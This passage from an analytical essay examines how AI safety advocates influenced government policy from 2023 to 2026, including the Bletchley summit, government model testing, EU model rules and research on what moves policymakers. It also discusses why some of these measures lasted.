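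| Matt Clifford, Jonathan Black and Bletchley | Catastrophic risk from frontier AI | International declaration | A summit already announced | Government posts | 83 | Non-binding | Summits continue on broader subjects |
| Government testing agreement | Companies checking their own models | Government tests before release | Bletchley summit | Sunak's backing | 162 | Voluntary | Deeper access, but Anthropic refused one test |
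| Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton | Loss of human control | Scientific panel; licences; safety budgets | Bletchley summit | Scientific standing | 185 | None | Regular report; stricter demands unmet |
| Safety nonprofits and donors | Extreme AI risk | Several, through grantees | ChatGPT | Money and trained staff | No single decision | None | More donors, more political attacks |
| RAND and the Washington advisers | Threats to national security | Reports on the largest models | Biden's planned order | Experts with White House contacts | 236 | Binding order | Trump revoked it; some testing returned |
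| EU model rules | A gap in a draft law | Duties for model developers | A bill under negotiation | Early drafting, support in Parliament | 856 | Binding, with fines | In force and enforceable |
| Licensing and an international agency | Release of dangerous models | Licences; inspectors | Senate hearing, UN debate | Sam Altman's access | No decision | None | Neither exists |

The period measured for evaluation runs from OpenAI's account of the GPT-4 tests to the White House commitments. For Hogarth, Clifford and Black, the period starts when they were appointed. It starts with the Downing Street meeting of 24 May for the testing agreement, and with Hinton's departure from Google for the scientists. The starting points for the two binding measures are Jason Matheny's Senate testimony of March 2023 and the Future of Life Institute's August 2021 paper.

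The binding measures took longest, as one would expect, because a minister can accept a voluntary promise without a vote or a legal basis. But the Washington figure falls from 236 days to 41 if the count starts with Jeff Alstott's more detailed testimony, so small differences between the rows mean little. Four of the cases also depended heavily on Sunak, so they are closer to a single British episode than to four separate confirmations of a pattern.

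### Access, money and preparation

When a decision was close, access counted for more than money. Mistral was a tiny start-up when it helped turn the French government against the EU's rules for AI models, while Meta's large lobbying budget did not keep catastrophic risk off the British agenda. Access got people a hearing and often some say over the details, but it did not get Altman the licensing agency he wanted, or Jess Whittlestone the oversight she wanted in place of voluntary promises.

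Access was also partly a result of the policy, since Hogarth and Clifford were appointed only after the government had committed to it. Money had an earlier and slower effect, by paying specialists to prepare before anyone in government wanted them.

Older proposals seem to have done better. The advocates carried nine main proposals: a halt, outside testing, a government testing team, a summit declaration, a scientific panel, reports on large models, the EU rules, licences and an international agency. Governments adopted six of them in some form. Advocates had drafted or tried out three of the nine before ChatGPT appeared, namely outside testing, the EU rules and the scientific panel, and governments adopted all three. If age made no difference, the chance that all three would fall among the six successes is:

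6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 ≈ 24 percent

So the pattern could easily be luck. Two of the older proposals, testing and the panel, were also cheap and non-binding, which may matter more than their age. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) attributes the AI safety community's influence to evaluations that produce numbers and to modular proposals that fit into existing rules. That description also fits the Brussels campaign, since the nonprofits were adding articles to a bill. A pause or an international inspectorate would have required governments to build almost everything from scratch.

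### How far each word travelled

Politicians used "extinction" in speeches, while governments put "safety" in the names of new institutions and "national security" in the policies they were still extending in 2026. Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen both repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence about the risk of extinction from AI, but the countries at Bletchley left "extinction" out of their declaration.

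Voters do not seem to have been the obstacle. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 percent of 1,001 US voters agreed with the extinction statement in a July 2023 YouGov poll. About 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024. Agreeing with a ready-made sentence is easy, though, and neither survey shows how many people would vote on the issue.

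Officials had a practical reason to prefer narrower words. Before the summit, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) reported sceptics' complaint that people warning of the gravest dangers had not explained how those dangers would arise. But governments were already familiar with biological weapons and cyberattacks. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* predicted that countries would agree fairly easily on measures against AI-designed biological agents, which an international convention already covered.

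Framing AI risk as a security issue also had drawbacks. The British institute stopped working on bias when it took its new name, and Trump's 2026 order covers models with advanced cyber abilities, not every danger AI might pose. A specific threat is easier for officials to act on than extinction, but it is also easier for critics to check. According to Leicht, warnings about AI-designed pathogens led some decision-makers to see the danger as more urgent than later evidence supported, which hurt the credibility of the people who had relied on those warnings.

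### Which cases pass the four tests

The proposals for outside testing, EU model rules and a scientific panel clearly existed before governments took them up. RAND's threshold only narrowly qualifies as a prior proposal, because RAND proposed it after the White House had begun drafting. Hogarth did not originate the taskforce, and Clifford and Black did not originate the summit.

Nearly everyone had access, including Altman, so access can't explain who succeeded. There is less evidence of what people did with their access. The published accounts do not link the Horizon fellows, Nitarshan Rajkumar or Black to any particular clause.

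Textual evidence is strongest for phrases and numbers that officials were unlikely to invent. The extinction statement in von der Leyen's speech is one example, and RAND's threshold in Biden's order is a weaker one. A third is the phrase "responsible capability scaling". The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists it among nine areas in which ministers had asked leading companies to describe their policies.

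Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy 38 days before that document. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls it the first policy of its kind. Civil servants are very unlikely to have come up with such an odd phrase independently. They may have used it in their request before Anthropic published, but Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, who had developed the framework, were already working with the taskforce, so the idea probably came from them either way. This is nearly conclusive evidence that they influenced what the government asked, although companies could ignore the request.

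The EU campaign does worse on this test, because other people were already using similar phrases and proposing similar thresholds.

No advocate was clearly necessary for a government to act at all. Even the summit had parallels. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the G7 had released a draft code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and Ulnicane, in *Governance fix?*, groups the summit with the G7 process and OECD reports as the first international initiatives on generative AI.

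The advocates had more influence on the form of policies and sometimes on their timing, as Hogarth probably did through his hiring and RAND through its recommendations on reporting. The counterfactual test doesn't work for the failed proposals because there is no government decision to explain, but these proposals provide the comparison group that studies of successful entrepreneurs often lack.

### Belfield's explanation

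Existential-risk think tanks had petitioned the British government for years about pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and by September 2023 it seemed more receptive. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who identifies as an effective altruist, gave his own side little credit for the change. He said he was "not sure we've gotten any better at it" and "I just think the world's gotten worse."

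Belfield's view deserves weight, partly because advocates usually have a reason to claim credit. His comparison is also reasonable, since similar groups had a similar message before and after circumstances changed. In the white paper of March 2023, ministers still treated existential risk as improbable after years of such petitions, which supports him. About two months later, before the government appointed Hogarth, officials were looking at ways to tighten the rules, according to *Rishi Sunak races to tighten rules for AI*.

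But an effort that stays the same can still be necessary. Suppose a proposal with advocates has a 2 percent chance of adoption in an ordinary year and a 50 percent chance when a policy window is open, while a proposal without advocates has no chance in either case. The window makes adoption 25 times more likely even though the advocates are no more persuasive, but only if the proposal has advocates. Belfield's observation helps to explain why the change came in 2023, but it is much less useful for judging whether the advocates were needed.

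The policy entrepreneurs' resources also changed. By the summer of 2023 they had results from tests on GPT-4 and the signatures of three company heads, and Hinton was free to speak. Some of these resources came from the new circumstances, so it is hard to separate the entrepreneurs' skill from their luck.

His explanation is also limited because a shared shock can't by itself account for the differences between governments. ChatGPT reached all the major Western countries at about the same time, but Britain built a testing institute, the European Parliament insisted on binding duties and France resisted them. Plausible reasons include leaders' aims, laws already in progress and the advice available in each place.

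The best later evidence for Belfield's argument comes from Washington. Advocates had failed to persuade the Trump administration, but Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview led it to return to voluntary model testing. Earlier preparation may still have affected the government's response, because officials could draw on a federal testing institute and on methods that safety researchers had developed.

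### Research on what moves policymakers

Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, studied the British change directly, using an approach that stresses the role of ideas in policy. She concludes that the UK changed how it governed AI in response to a perceived crisis, which people described as a threat to humanity. She also suggests that the ability to set the agenda for digital policy is becoming a distinct form of power.

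Her conclusion fits the sequence of events between March and November. But the models that made talk of a crisis believable were released in the same months as the talk, so a study of one country can't easily separate the effects of the two. A prime minister might also adopt the language of crisis after deciding to act, to help explain the decision.

An experiment can separate the effect of a message from the effect of events around it. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly assigned six versions of the email. Each version contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and emphasized either technological competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial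 recognition.

The researchers measured engagement by whether recipients clicked links to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar that December. Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. The researchers concluded only that stories were as effective as expertise. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that ethical messages did as well as economic ones, regardless of party.

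The design is strong because random assignment prevents interested legislators from being selected to receive better emails. But the percentages are relative, so the number of extra responses depends on the base rate. If 100 in every 1,000 offices responded to the background email, a 34 percent rise would add 34 offices. If only 10 responded, it would add three or four. A click also does not show how a legislator would vote, and the experiment did not compare either frame with a warning of extinction.

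The state legislators' offices that responded most were in well-resourced legislatures and in states with little experience of AI policy. The British government in early 2023 was somewhat similar, with a large professional civil service but very little expertise in frontier AI. That may help explain why it listened so readily to a few outside specialists, though state legislators and British ministers work under very different pressures.

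In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) examined who leads Congress's attention to AI. He collected about 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages on AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He then used time-series models to estimate whether each group's attention moves with another's, after accounting for the group's existing trend.

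When public messages rose by one standard deviation, Congress posted about 1.5 more messages that week than its average of 6.7, an increase of 22 percent. A similar rise in *New York Times* coverage went with a 13 percent increase in Congress's messages, while Congress had an effect of only about 2 percent on the public. A second model, which included all three groups and allowed for delays of up to two weeks, also suggested that the public led Congress.

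The public appeared to influence Congress only on AI in general and its economic uses. Schiff found no statistically significant link for messages about ethics or international competition. The share of Congress's AI messages that concerned ethics still grew from almost zero to about half over the three years. Academics, campaigners or congressional staff might have caused that growth, but Schiff did not measure their activity.

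People who use the hashtag #AI are unlikely to resemble the general public. An outside event can also move voters and legislators in the same week without either group leading the other. ChatGPT's release was such an event, so the results from 2017 to 2019 can't show who led whom in 2023. Schiff also cites an earlier study of 100 policy topics in which the general public did not lead Congress.

In Sweden, academics were more visible than politicians. Bruinsma and colleagues studied 74 opinion articles about AI and found that people affiliated with academia wrote 31, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. They take this as preliminary support for the view that an academic elite was steering the debate. That view fits the attention Bengio and Hinton received elsewhere, but article counts don't measure whether academics persuaded ministers.

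### Why some gains lasted

The number of people who must agree to undo a policy explains its survival better than legal force alone. Biden's reporting duty was binding but lasted 448 days, while the British institute survived two changes of prime minister without a statute. Trump could end the reporting duty alone, but the EU would have to pass another law to remove its model rules.

The institute survived even though a British prime minister could have closed it at any time. One possible explanation is Leicht's argument, made in December 2024, that new institutes meet little resistance because they impose few burdens. Rules against future dangers bring paperwork immediately, while any benefit comes later and may be invisible. He thought advocates had attempted too much in the 2023 policy window, and that established institutes would have influence when the next one opened.

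The British institute's letter to Andy Burnham in 2026 fits that prediction. The EU's experience fits it less well. Leicht doubted how far the AI Act would reach, but the Commission can now inspect models and fine their developers. He acknowledges that his argument also assumes clear warnings will come before AI causes a catastrophe. If they don't, waiting for a better window could mean acting too late.

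Support from more than one party helped in Britain, where Labour kept an institution the Conservatives had created. In the US, by contrast, *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) describes early AI policymaking as appearing bipartisan and examines what triggered it to become partisan.

Some policies survived by changing. The summits continued after their hosts moved on to other subjects. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025. Two months later, Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause that had made its policy distinctive. The number of companies with a policy is therefore a poor measure of how much they have promised.

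The institutes may also have lasted because they had so little power. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) recommends that governments give them formal duties in a crisis, the money to carry them out, and conditions set in advance that trigger emergency powers. It argues that whether a crisis leads to effective governance depends partly on four linked factors: how people frame the incident, who has legitimate authority, whether channels for coordination exist, and whether the main actors' incentives align. The British institute has expertise and contacts but little authority. By Leicht's reasoning, giving it the power to stop a model would give companies a new reason to oppose it. That power would make the institute more useful in an emergency but could also make it harder to keep.
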